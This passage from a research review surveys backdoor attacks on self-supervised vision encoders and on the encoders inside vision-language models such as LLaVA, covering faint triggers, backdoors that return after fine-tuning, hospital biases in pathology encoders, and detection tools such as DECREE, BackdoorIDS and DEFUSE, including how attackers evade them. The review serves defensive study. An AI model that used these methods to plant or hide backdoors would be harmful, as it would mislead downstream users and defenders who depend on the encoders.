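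They explain that self-supervised training teaches the encoder to ignore this kind of change. Contrastive learning alters pictures in ways that include shifting or removing their colours, and an encoder that has learned to ignore these changes completely gives a picture the same vector before and after any of them. If the trigger is one of these changes, the triggered picture gets the same vector as the clean one, so no backdoor is possible.

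Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem, but it holds only while the encoder remains insensitive to those changes. An attacker who controls the weights can train the encoder to respond to one of them. The theorem explains why faint triggers are difficult to plant, but it doesn't rule them out.

The INACTIVE attack trains a second network to add the trigger as colour changes that people barely notice but that differ from those the encoder has learned to ignore. The attacker therefore has to know how the model owner altered images during pre-training, which BadEncoder does not require. An attacker who owns the model already knows this, and one who republishes it can look it up if the owner has published the training method, as Meta did for DINOv3.

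INACTIVE had an average ASR of 99.09% over the same six combinations, and 98.66% on Google's ImageNet encoder. Average clean accuracy barely changed, from 72.96% to 73.10%, but with the CIFAR10 encoder, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on STL10 and 2.7 on traffic signs, and rose by 2.2 on house numbers.

Zhang and colleagues used standard image-similarity scores to measure how visible the triggers were. One of them, SSIM, gives identical pictures a score of 1. Pictures with INACTIVE's trigger scored 0.96, and pictures with BadEncoder's patch scored 0.84. These scores only roughly indicate what a person would notice, especially in pictures this small.

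Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, got weaker results when they reran an earlier version of the attack, from a 2024 preprint, on the same six combinations. Its ASR ranged from 75% to 87% and averaged about 80%. Their own attack, which also fits the trigger to each picture, averaged 96%. As with poisoned training images, each new attack scored highest when its inventors tested it. Even so, 80% is far above what the older faint triggers achieved, so hiding the trigger no longer removes most of the attack's effect.

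### From wrong labels to false descriptions

Released encoders also serve as the visual part of vision-language models. In these systems, a language model takes the encoder's feature vectors and a user's question about a picture, and answers in ordinary sentences. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder and MiniGPT-4 uses an EVA encoder. The developers of both kept the encoder frozen during training.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, altered only the vision encoders. In their attack, BadVision, the attacker picks a target image, such as a cat lying on a carpet, rather than a target class. The altered encoder gives every triggered picture features close to those of the target image. The trigger is a fixed pattern of faint noise that changes each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The attacker needs no knowledge of the language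 model or its tasks. Liu and Zhang used only 5,000 photographs as the shadow dataset.

An attack counted as successful if the model's caption mentioned the main content of the target image. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, over five image datasets. The first column of results is a useful baseline because noise of the same strength can sometimes mislead a clean encoder.

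| Model | Noise alone, clean encoder | BadEncoder | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | 25.0 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 (EVA) | 2.0 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

BadEncoder's failure on CLIP is surprising, because Jia and colleagues reported success rates of over 99%. In Liu and Zhang's version, the attack damaged the encoder. Its vectors for ordinary pictures had an average similarity of only about 0.55 to the original ones, and LLaVA performed badly even without the trigger. Liu and Zhang suggest that this CLIP encoder was too small to learn the backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour. The task was also harder because the attacker had to control all the numbers that a vision-language model uses for each picture. There may be more than 40,000 of them, whereas a classifier typically uses a vector of a few hundred.

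Poisoning gave the attacker much less control over these features than BadVision did. Liu and Zhang tested Carlini and Terzis's caption-poisoning attack on a smaller CLIP encoder, where it raised the average similarity between triggered pictures and the target image only from 0.232 to 0.265. BadVision raised this similarity from about 0.29 to 0.85 on the CLIP encoder in LLaVA.

With the altered encoder, LLaVA lost an average of 1.4 points on eight tests of captioning and question answering when the pictures had no trigger. With the trigger, its performance fell by an average of 77.6%. It still answered nearly 35% of questions correctly on two of the tests, but over a third of the questions on those tests had only two possible answers, and on these it scored 54%, close to chance. On open-ended questions it scored 14.73%.

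The resulting errors are more varied than a wrong label. In one example, a user shows the model a red traffic light and asks whether they can keep their speed. With the clean encoder, the model answers that they must slow down. With the backdoor active, it answers yes and describes a tree-lined road. This answer fits a different scene, so a reader would notice the error only by looking at the picture.

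The same altered encoder gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% in both the 7-billion-parameter and the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, with no further work by the attacker. Attackers who alter the language model have to start again for each version. In one test, Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the encoder on 30,000 clean pictures instead of keeping it frozen, and still measured an average ASR of 94.17%.

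### When a system bypasses the altered part

Some downstream owners of CLIP attach a head to the image encoder, some use only the text encoder, and others use both to search for or rank pictures. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, examined how far a backdoor carries over from one use to another. Their audit method, DIFE, keeps a backdoored checkpoint fixed and changes only how the surrounding system uses it. They rebuilt five published attacks on the same CLIP model, a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, and tested them mainly on CIFAR10.

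When an outside team reproduced BadEncoder on a vision transformer, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.98% in zero-shot classification and 99.96% when a new classifier was trained on the frozen image encoder. Liu and Zhang's failure with the attack therefore seems to result from their harder task or from how they adapted it.

Xiang and colleagues then swapped clean and altered halves of each model to find which half carried the backdoor. The table gives their success rates for three attacks, in per cent.

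| Attack | Both halves clean | Only image encoder altered | Only text encoder altered | Both halves from the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.88 | 99.98 | 9.88 | 99.98 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 9.91 | 99.99 | 9.94 | 100.00 |
| BadTextTower | 0.10 | 0.10 | 99.10 | 99.10 |

In the BadEncoder experiments, replacing the backdoored image encoder with a clean one brings the attack success rate (ASR) back to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Any model that reuses the backdoored encoder inherits the backdoor.

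Contrastive poisoning is the caption attack of Carlini and Terzis. In their tests, the backdoor sometimes failed against a linear head, but in the audit by Xiang and colleagues, it had a 100% attack success rate against a classifier trained on the frozen image features. Downstream owners therefore cannot rely on attaching their own head to avoid this attack. However, Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's finished weights and used ten classes, which may have made the backdoor easier to plant than in the original tests.

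The audit's results for retrieval, in which a system searches a collection for the best match to a query, are harder to interpret. BadEncoder scored 0.01%. Xiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor weakens when a system bypasses the altered part, but retrieval still uses the image encoder, comparing image vectors with text vectors as zero-shot classification does. A triggered picture whose vector lies close to "a photo of an airplane" should appear when someone searches for aeroplanes. The low score probably reflects what the test counted as success, and it does not show that an image search engine is safe if strangers can upload pictures to it. The swapped halves are better evidence that bypassing the altered part weakens the backdoor.

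Some combinations cannot be tested, such as a coloured square in a system that reads only text. Xiang and colleagues mark them as not applicable instead of scoring them as zero, because a zero would make it look as if the checkpoint had passed a test.

BadTextTower, their own attack, alters only the text encoder. Its success rate in the table is the share of aeroplane pictures that the model matches to a car description that contains the trigger. When a system used only the image encoder, the rate was 0.17%. A downstream owner who attaches a head to that encoder would therefore inherit almost none of the attack, and someone who tested only that encoder would find almost nothing wrong with the checkpoint. In searches of a standard collection of captioned photographs, however, the share of searches that ranked the attacker's target first rose by 52.5 percentage points when the query included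 the trigger.

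## Experiments on what fine-tuning keeps and removes

Most of the experiments described so far kept the encoder frozen. A downstream owner might expect training the whole model on clean pictures to remove any backdoor, and an early experiment supports this.

### A backdoor that full fine-tuning removed

*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the latent backdoor, which Jia and colleagues later compared with BadEncoder. The attacker alters a network so that pictures containing a trigger produce nearly the same values at a chosen inner layer as pictures of the target class. The released model doesn't need to include that class. For example, if the target is a particular politician, the backdoor has no effect until a downstream owner uses the model to build a classifier that recognises the politician.

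In the main test, Yao and colleagues started with a 16-layer face-recognition network that its developers had trained on 2.6 million labelled photographs. They planted the backdoor at layer 14 and retrained the last two layers to recognise 65 other people. The ASR was 100%. When they also retrained any layer before the 14th, it fell to 0%. (*Poison-then-Hide* gives the starting figure as 99%.)

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell as the team trained more layers, because their set of about 6,000 pictures of the 65 people was too small for training the whole network. An attacker can also discourage full fine-tuning by recommending which layers to freeze. This advice would not seem odd, because tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer.

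The attack was much weaker when Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor in earlier layers. They thought an attacker with more data and computing power might make the attack work there, in which case a downstream owner would have to retrain more of the network to remove the backdoor.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain how a fault can survive training. For a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$ (0 or 1), each training step changes the weights *w* by a multiple of

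$$\nabla \ell = \big(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where σ converts the classifier's score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so the change always points along the training picture itself.

Suppose each picture consists of three numbers, the pre-trained weights are (1, 2, 5), and every downstream picture has a zero in third place. Fine-tuning can change the 1 and the 2, but the 5 stays the same however long training runs, so a trigger that puts a 1 in third place will still add 5 to the score. A linear classifier fine-tuned on 10,000 real pictures of 150,528 values each keeps its pre-trained weights in at least 140,528 independent directions.

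Deep networks do not separate directions this cleanly. The same weights process the trigger and everything else, so training on clean pictures also changes the response to the trigger and may overwrite the backdoor by accident. The latent backdoor was probably easy to overwrite because it needed a close match at one layer. In a test on traffic signs, random trigger patterns gave an ASR below 20%, while the pattern Yao and colleagues fitted to the network gave 100%. Longer training lets the weights move further, which makes overwriting more likely but does not guarantee it.

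Salman and colleagues pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged and trained a network with those labels. They then adapted the network to several clean datasets and measured how often adding the square to a picture made the classifier get it wrong when it had previously got it right. The square caused more of these errors than it did in classifiers built on a clean network, both with linear probing and with full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning reduced the effect. The number of dog pictures with the square had no consistent effect on how many errors it caused in the adapted classifiers.

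They then pasted the square onto downstream training pictures at random, so that it no longer predicted any class. Full fine-tuning on these pictures removed the fault, but training only the head did not remove it completely. A downstream owner can therefore train away a known trigger by fine-tuning the encoder along with the head. The owner cannot do this for a secret trigger, because they do not know what to paste.

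### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

*Poison-then-Hide*, from November 2026, provides the strongest evidence against relying on full fine-tuning to remove backdoors. The attacker trains the encoder on the kind of task its users are likely to have, plants a backdoor at the same time, and suppresses the backdoor before release. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data then restores it. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

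The team tested the attack on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue pictures with and without tumour, and chose "no tumour" as the target class. A classifier that ignores the trigger completely would still put about half of these pictures in the target class, because about half show no tumour. The team therefore also reported a stricter measure, the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq y^*,\ f(x_i)\neq y^*,\ f(x_i\oplus t)=y^*\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq y^*\}}$$

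The denominator counts the pictures that do not belong to the target class *y*\*. The numerator counts how many of these the classifier *f* puts in the target class with the trigger *t* but not without it. With a ResNet-50 network, for example, the latent backdoor had an ASR of 57.02% on Camelyon17 but a flip rate of only 1.89%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from pictures that the classifier put in the target class even without the trigger.

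The table gives flip rates in per cent after full fine-tuning on clean data. FAB and Hibernated Backdoor are earlier attacks that also rely on fine-tuning to activate the backdoor. For Camelyon17, the downstream owner trained on pictures from three hospitals and the team tested on a fourth. UC Merced is a set of aerial scenes, with "parking lot" as the target. The attacker had used a different collection of aerial scenes.

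| Attack | ResNet-50, Camelyon17 | ResNet-50, UC Merced | DINOv2, Camelyon17 | DINOv2, UC Merced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 71.81 | 87.46 | 40.47 | 39.74 |
| FAB | 58.34 | 17.93 | 23.15 | 5.29 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 63.26 | 12.33 | 13.94 | 3.38 |
| Latent backdoor | 1.89 | 0.14 | 2.49 | 0.87 |

The DINOv2 results matter most because DINOv2 is the predecessor of DINOv3. On Camelyon17, the trigger changed the prediction from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 40.47% of tumour pictures, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was 99.32%. The 40.47% is an average over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 points either way. The interval for UC Merced is about 9 points.

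Full fine-tuning was already unreliable against the older attacks. On Camelyon17 with ResNet-50, both FAB and Hibernated Backdoor changed the model's classification of more than half of the tumour images. On house numbers, their attack success rates after fine-tuning were 52.33% and 53.81%, close to the new attack's 54.10%. The new attack's clearest advantage was on aerial scenes.

The team found that their backdoor survived better in encoders that had learned the downstream task better during the attack (correlation 0.54). They suggest that the backdoor then uses the same features as the downstream task, so fine-tuning that preserves those features also preserves the backdoor. This is plausible, but the correlation was slightly negative for Hibernated Backdoor, and the paper's mathematics does not explain why fine-tuning reactivates a suppressed backdoor.

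It is also unclear how well the backdoor was hidden before fine-tuning. On aerial scenes of the type the attacker used, the ASR with ResNet-50 rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87.05% afterwards. But before fine-tuning, the model classified only 2.09% of ordinary scenes correctly, which is about the rate expected from guessing among 45 classes. The low starting ASR is therefore weak evidence that someone who trained only a head on the released encoder would find nothing wrong.

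### How far the attack reaches

A large amount of clean data did not remove the backdoor. In one test on house numbers, the attacker had 3,000 pictures and the downstream owner had about 600,000, yet the ASR was still 55.29%. (A classifier that ignored the trigger would score about 10%, on average over the ten digits.)

The choice of pictures in the downstream training set mattered more than their number. The team took 919 pictures that the attacker had altered and added clean, correctly labelled versions to that set. The ASR was 7.22% when three-quarters of them were added and 0.00% when all were. Few owners would happen to have the attacker's pictures, but the result suggests that the faint trigger could not fool the classifier without the backdoor.

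The attacker has to anticipate the type of task and the target class, and needs some pictures of both. Even then, a change in the style of the pictures can defeat the attack. The team prepared a backdoor for the house numbers in SVHN and tested it on MNIST, which contains the same ten digits in handwriting. The flip rate was 45.22% on house numbers and 1.07% when the same classifiers were tested on handwriting. When the downstream owner fine-tuned on MNIST, the flip rate was 0.04% and accuracy on ordinary pictures was 99.39%. An encoder altered for one hospital's tissue pictures might therefore threaten another hospital that does similar work, but would probably be harmless in a classifier for road signs.

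Low-rank adaptation offered no protection in the only run that tested it. After training 2.54% of a small network's parameters, the attack success rate on house numbers was 54.98%, about the same as after full fine-tuning. This one result is not enough to show how low-rank adaptation would affect a vision transformer.

### Defences against the dormant backdoor

The team tried seven defences, and most failed. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the five released encoders and only one of the five fine-tuned models, and it did not identify that model's real target class. DECREE, which looks for triggers in encoders directly, flagged none of the ten models. DeDe, which filters incoming images, rejected 79% to 89% of clean images, and most of the triggered images it let through were still classified as the target class.

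Three other methods are meant to repair a model without first finding the trigger's owner or origin. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for ResNet-50 on aerial scenes immediately after the repair and after further training on clean data. Without repair, the ASR after fine-tuning was 87.05%.

| Repair | Immediately afterwards | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning of the released encoder | 0.16 | 60.46 |
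| Fine-Pruning of the fine-tuned model | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| MIMIC on the released encoder, with a clean reference encoder | 0.33 | 19.93 |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, with a clean reference encoder | 0.33 | 6.70 |
| MARTINI | 99.85 | 81.50 |

The low figures for the released encoder mean little because the backdoor was already dormant. Fine-Pruning the fine-tuned model weakened an active backdoor, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from about 92% to 62%. The training that restored accuracy also restored much of the backdoor. A downstream owner who tests a model just after repairing it and then trains it further could therefore wrongly believe it is safe.

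MIMIC did best on the fine-tuned model, but it needed a clean reference encoder. An owner who has one could often use it instead of the suspect encoder. With a pruned copy of the suspect encoder as the reference, the ASR rose again to 25.06% on the fine-tuned model and 47.49% on the released one.

CLIP-Inspector, which works only on CLIP models, was the exception. It flagged all five backdoored models, and its repair reduced the attack success rate to 2.15% while keeping accuracy at 95.07%. The test included no clean models, so it does not show how often the method would flag one by mistake.

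### Biases that nobody planted

Fine-tuning can also preserve faults that arise without an attacker. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which only the dogs appeared with people. They then adapted it to pictures without people, which included no counterexamples to the link between people and dogs. The classifier still leaned towards "dog" when a person was present, whether they had fine-tuned the whole network or only the head.

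In a test on celebrity portraits, researchers exaggerated an existing imbalance in the pre-training data so that most of the old faces were men and most of the young faces were women. Classifiers then fine-tuned on a set with equal numbers of young and old women still tended to label men as old. Adding men to the downstream data while keeping both ages equally common did not remove the bias when only the head was trained.

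Those two biases were deliberate exaggerations, but ImageNet already contains similar ones. For example, a yellow circle makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues pasted yellow circles onto pictures from CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball class. The circles skewed the predictions of classifiers that started from ImageNet weights, even after full fine-tuning, but barely skewed those of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

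All these networks learned from labelled pictures, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about self-supervised encoders. But the argument about directions that training never changes does not depend on labels in pre-training, and an encoder can learn from unlabelled pictures that dogs and people tend to appear together.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with almost no loss of accuracy. They agree with Salman and colleagues that the content of the downstream data matters. The two papers differ mainly in how easily better-chosen data fixes the problem, and the failures Salman and colleagues reported were clearest when the encoder stayed frozen. Someone still has to suspect a particular bias before they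 can choose data to correct it.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathology provides the clearest evidence of an unplanned fault in self-supervised encoders. Laboratories use different stains and scanners to produce images of tissue slices. Most recent pathology encoders are trained with DINOv2 or DINOv3, which are self-supervised methods. In *Nature Communications*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out that self-supervised training captures any differences in the data, including these technical ones.

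de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten public encoders record where a slide came from. For each picture, they found the *k* = 50 others with the closest feature vectors and computed a robustness index:

$$R_k=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{I}(y_{ij}=y_i)}{\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{I}(c_{ij}=c_i)}$$

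Here $y_i$ is the cancer type of picture *i* and $c_i$ is the medical centre it came from, while $y_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ are the cancer type and medical centre of its *j*-th nearest neighbour. If, on average, 30 neighbours share a picture's cancer type and 40 share its medical centre, the index is 0.75. An index below 1 means that the medical centre influences which pictures get similar vectors more than the cancer type does.

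The test used 2,000 pictures of five cancer types from five centres. Virchow2 was the only encoder with an index above 1, scoring 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's feature vectors identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

An encoder that records which medical centre an image came from does no harm if the classifier doesn't use that information, so De Jong and colleagues examined the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When Phikon-v2's vectors led to a wrong label, more than 95% of the closest neighbours with that label came from the same centre as the image, compared with about 20% if the centre had no influence.

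The danger is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the downstream data. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because it came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy samples. The hospital's signature had much the same effect as a trigger in a poisoned downstream training set, although nobody had put it there deliberately.

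In a larger study, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. All 20 encoders they tested had robustness problems. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the encoders' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores use a revised index with a maximum of 1, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692). Correcting image colours and adjusting the feature vectors reduced diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them.

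The ranking of encoders does not seem to depend on one dataset. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a different measure to 20 encoders and found similar rankings on three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90.

Fine-tuning can weaken the signatures when designed to do so. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten encoders to be less sensitive to stains and scanners. The average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Before this training, Phikon-v2's vectors for lymph-node pictures clustered by medical centre (agreement score 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but not by the presence of tumour (0.00). Afterwards, the scores were 0.01 for centre and 0.67 for tumour, even though the fine-tuning data included none of the five centres in the test.

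The improvement varied between encoders. The original Phikon's index rose only from 0.476 to 0.630, and was still 0.244 on the lymph-node pictures. Performance on other tasks generally improved, but some scores fell slightly. For example, UNI2-h's linear probing score fell from 86.3 to 85.5. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) also reports a higher index for every encoder tested, with gains of 0.048 to 0.366. Low-rank adaptation may help too. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) combined a form of it with strong alterations of the training pictures and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the features.

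These results do not show that ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect. A hospital that trains a classifier only on its own slides gives the model no examples of other stains or scanners from which it could learn to ignore such differences. If one scanner scanned most of the tumour slides, training could even strengthen the shortcut.

Waiv, the company behind the Filiot study, published its retrained versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k on Hugging Face as Phaet and Mascaret. Waiv has the same position in the supply chain as the republisher in the BadEncoder threat model, but its changes are public and intended to help users.

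### Weaknesses that every classifier shares

An attacker can also exploit an encoder that nobody has altered. Adversarial examples are pictures with small changes that cause a model to make mistakes. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can use a public encoder to compute a single change that causes mistakes on many pictures and in many downstream classifiers. The method, AdvEncoder, searches for a change that moves the pictures' feature vectors far from their original positions. The attacker needs the encoder and a collection of pictures, but no knowledge of the downstream task.

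Zhou and colleagues tested encoders from 14 training methods, each with four downstream datasets. On encoders trained on ImageNet, faint noise succeeded 67% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the training method, and a visible patch covering 3% of the picture succeeded 91% to 95% of the time. For the original DINO, the averages were 73.1% with noise and 92.8% with the patch. These rates are not comparable with the ASRs of backdoors, because this attack aims to cause any error, whereas a backdoor has to produce one particular class.

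AdvEncoder succeeds partly because these classifiers are vulnerable to attacks in general. On STL10, older methods for computing noise had success rates of up to 53.6% against six of the encoders, compared with 53% to 62% for AdvEncoder. Its advantage was larger with patches, which succeeded 82% to 91% of the time, compared with 35% to 79% for an older patch method.

The genuine encoder has this weakness, so a downstream owner cannot avoid it by checking that the download is authentic. Full fine-tuning did not remove it either. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned encoders from one training method, MoCo v2+, on ten classes from each of the four datasets, and the attack still worked well. Training an encoder on adversarial examples before release slightly weakened the noise attack, but stronger noise restored its effect. This training had no effect on the patch attack.

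Fine-tuning can change such weaknesses. Nern and colleagues found that it made one encoder much more robust and another much less so. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), which builds a defence against these attacks into fine-tuning, reports that enough downstream data helped produce a more robust classifier. In pathology, the training that Filiot and colleagues designed for stains and scanners also made all ten encoders less vulnerable in a standard test of adversarial attacks. Virchow2's vulnerability score fell from 31.1 to 7.7, but Phikon-v2's fell only from 41.9 to 38.8.

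## Tests of methods that detect or repair altered encoders

Downstream owners cannot rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, so researchers have built tools that look for altered encoders or try to repair them. The tools an owner can use depend on what they have. An owner with labelled pictures can train a classifier and scan it. An owner with the weights and some unlabelled pictures can inspect the encoder itself or train a cleaner copy, and one with a second, trusted encoder can compare the two. Someone who can only run pictures through the model, for example through a paid service, can still screen incoming pictures one at a time.

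### Inspecting the encoder

Scanning a finished classifier for a backdoor works only if one of its classes is the attacker's target. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues altered a CIFAR10 encoder so that it represented pictures containing the trigger much like pictures of the house number "1". Among classifiers built on this encoder, Neural Cleanse flagged the one for house numbers (anomaly index 2.18) but not those for objects (1.23) or traffic signs (1.49).

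DECREE, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no classifier. It works because a backdoored encoder gives nearly the same feature vector to every picture that contains the trigger. The average cosine similarity between the feature vectors of 1,024 random pictures was about 0.22 with a clean encoder and 0.24 with a backdoored one. Adding the trigger to every picture raised the average to 0.29 with the clean encoder and 0.99 with the backdoored one.

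The owner doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes pictures look alike to the encoder. Let *x*′ be picture *x* with the pattern Δ pasted on through a mask *m*, as in Neural Cleanse. The search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \|m\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(h(x'_p),h(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

where *N* is the number of pictures in a batch. DECREE then divides the size of the pattern by the largest size possible for a picture of those dimensions, and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. A clean encoder usually needs a much larger pattern, because its vectors for different pictures are spread out.

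Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders and 2 of the clean ones. The three it missed had captions rather than pictures as their targets. Several captions can describe one class, so the triggered vectors were less tightly packed. DECREE's search also worked with pictures from outside the pre-training set, and it took 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders.

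These results make DECREE look somewhat better than it is. For the attacks that targeted a picture, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time, and every encoder was a ResNet, an older type of network than the vision transformer. They acknowledge that DECREE may miss faint patterns that cover the whole picture, such as CTRL's, and the weaker patch attack of Saha and colleagues. DECREE also missed the *Poison-then-Hide* backdoors, which CLIP-Inspector, a 2026 scanner for CLIP models, detected.

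An attacker who knows about DECREE can evade it. Feng and colleagues trained an encoder to keep its triggered vectors apart from one another while still moving them towards the target. The smallest pattern then had a relative size of 0.14, above the threshold. The ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The team counts this drop in DECREE's favour, but a backdoor that works on about 70% of pictures is still dangerous.

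DECREE also does not cover backdoors that respond to words, such as BadTextTower. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scan text encoders for these backdoors by searching for an artificial word that makes the vectors of all the words in a sentence alike. The search found features with this effect in OpenAI's official CLIP, although nobody had planted them, so they added a step to separate natural features from planted ones. With this step, the method had an F1 score of 89.9% on 3,600 models, a measure that reflects both missed backdoors and false alarms. Scanners for image encoders could face the same problem, because a clean image encoder may also have odd shortcuts.

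### Screening pictures one at a time

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects triggered pictures without extra data or training. The method covers a picture bit by bit and measures how its feature vector changes. A trigger dominates the vector while it is visible, so covering other parts of the picture changes the vector little. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the encoder responds to the rest of the picture and the vector changes abruptly. A clean picture's vector changes more gradually.

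The software divides the picture into 256 squares and covers them one at a time, in random order, until three-quarters are covered. It runs all these versions through the encoder to get a vector for each, then measures the average cosine distance between the first five vectors. It multiplies this average by a fixed factor (5 for small encoders, 50 for CLIP) to get the radius that a standard clustering method uses to group the vectors. If the vectors form more than one group, the software flags the picture.

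Suppose the first five vectors of a triggered picture are 0.0002 apart on average. With a factor of 50, the radius is 0.01, so a later jump of 0.3 splits the vectors into two groups. If a clean picture's first five vectors are 0.004 apart on average, the radius is 0.2, and vectors that change in small steps stay in one group.

Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS against the attacks BadEncoder, BadVision, DRUPE and BadCLIP. DRUPE is a variant of BadEncoder that makes triggered vectors harder to tell from clean ones, and BadCLIP fits its trigger to CLIP. BackdoorIDS detected 82.8% to 97.0% of triggered pictures, but it also flagged 17.4% to 28.4% of clean ones.

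That false-alarm rate is the method's main weakness. For BadCLIP on a vision transformer, it flagged 95.8% of triggered pictures and 25.8% of clean ones. If one picture in 10,000 carried a trigger, there would be about 2,600 false alarms for every triggered picture. When the team counted each flagged clean picture as an error, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9%. A hospital could perhaps have a person check the flagged pictures, but a car reading traffic signs could not. A larger factor reduces false alarms but misses more triggers.

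Screening took about 0.03 seconds per picture on small encoders, 0.2 seconds on CLIP and 3.2 seconds on LLaVA, which takes almost 10 seconds to answer even without screening. Heavy JPEG compression stopped the method from working on the CLIP transformer. The main tests include no trigger designed to evade the method. A trigger whose effect faded gradually as squares disappeared might produce no sudden jump.

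DeDe, which Hou, Li and Yao introduced in 2025, tries to detect triggered pictures by rebuilding them. A decoder receives part of the picture and the suspect encoder's feature vector for it, and fills in the rest. If the picture shows a panda but the vector describes a banana, the rebuilt picture should differ from the original. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeDe detected 89.0% of triggered pictures from BadEncoder but only 7.0% from BadVision, with false-alarm rates of 18.5% to 29.7%.

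According to *DEFUSE*, from August 2026, such failures can occur because the visible part of the picture gives the decoder so much information that it makes little use of the suspect vector. In one test on small traffic-sign pictures, a trigger 4 pixels wide succeeded 96% of the time, but DeDe rebuilt the pictures almost perfectly and did not reliably distinguish triggered ones from clean ones. DeDe also compares pictures pixel by pixel, which works poorly on larger images.

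DEFUSE gives its image generator nothing but the suspect vector. The defender fine-tunes Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to draw pictures from the suspect encoder's vectors. The defender then uses DINOv2 to compare each incoming picture with its redrawn version:

$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(x),\ \phi(G(h(x)))\big)$$

Here *h* is the suspect encoder, *G* is the generator and φ is DINOv2. The two pictures only need to show the same kind of thing. A low score suggests a trigger.

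Against seven attacks, DEFUSE caught 75.5% to 98.0% of triggered pictures, and 77.0% to 92.3% of the pictures it flagged had a trigger. The scores of weaker methods suggest that half the test pictures carried a trigger, in which case DEFUSE's false-alarm rates were roughly 8% to 23%. A generator trained on everyday photographs also worked on medical images, with false-alarm rates of 8% on skin lesions and 17% on chest X-rays.

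The team also let the attacker add faint noise that makes a triggered picture and its redrawn version look alike to DINOv2. This lowered the AUROC, the chance that a triggered picture looks more suspicious than a clean one, to 0.78. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding random noise to the pictures brought the AUROC back up to 0.90, though an attacker could prepare for that too.

DEFUSE can redraw a suspicious picture instead of rejecting it. For caption poisoning on CLIP, redrawing cut the attack success rate from 95.2% to 8.0%, but the model classified only 22.0% of the redrawn pictures correctly.

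### Training a cleaner copy

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, a method that tries to repair a suspect encoder. It trains a new encoder, starting from random weights, to imitate the suspect one on a small set of clean pictures. The backdoor stays inactive on clean pictures, so the new encoder is meant to learn everything except the backdoor.

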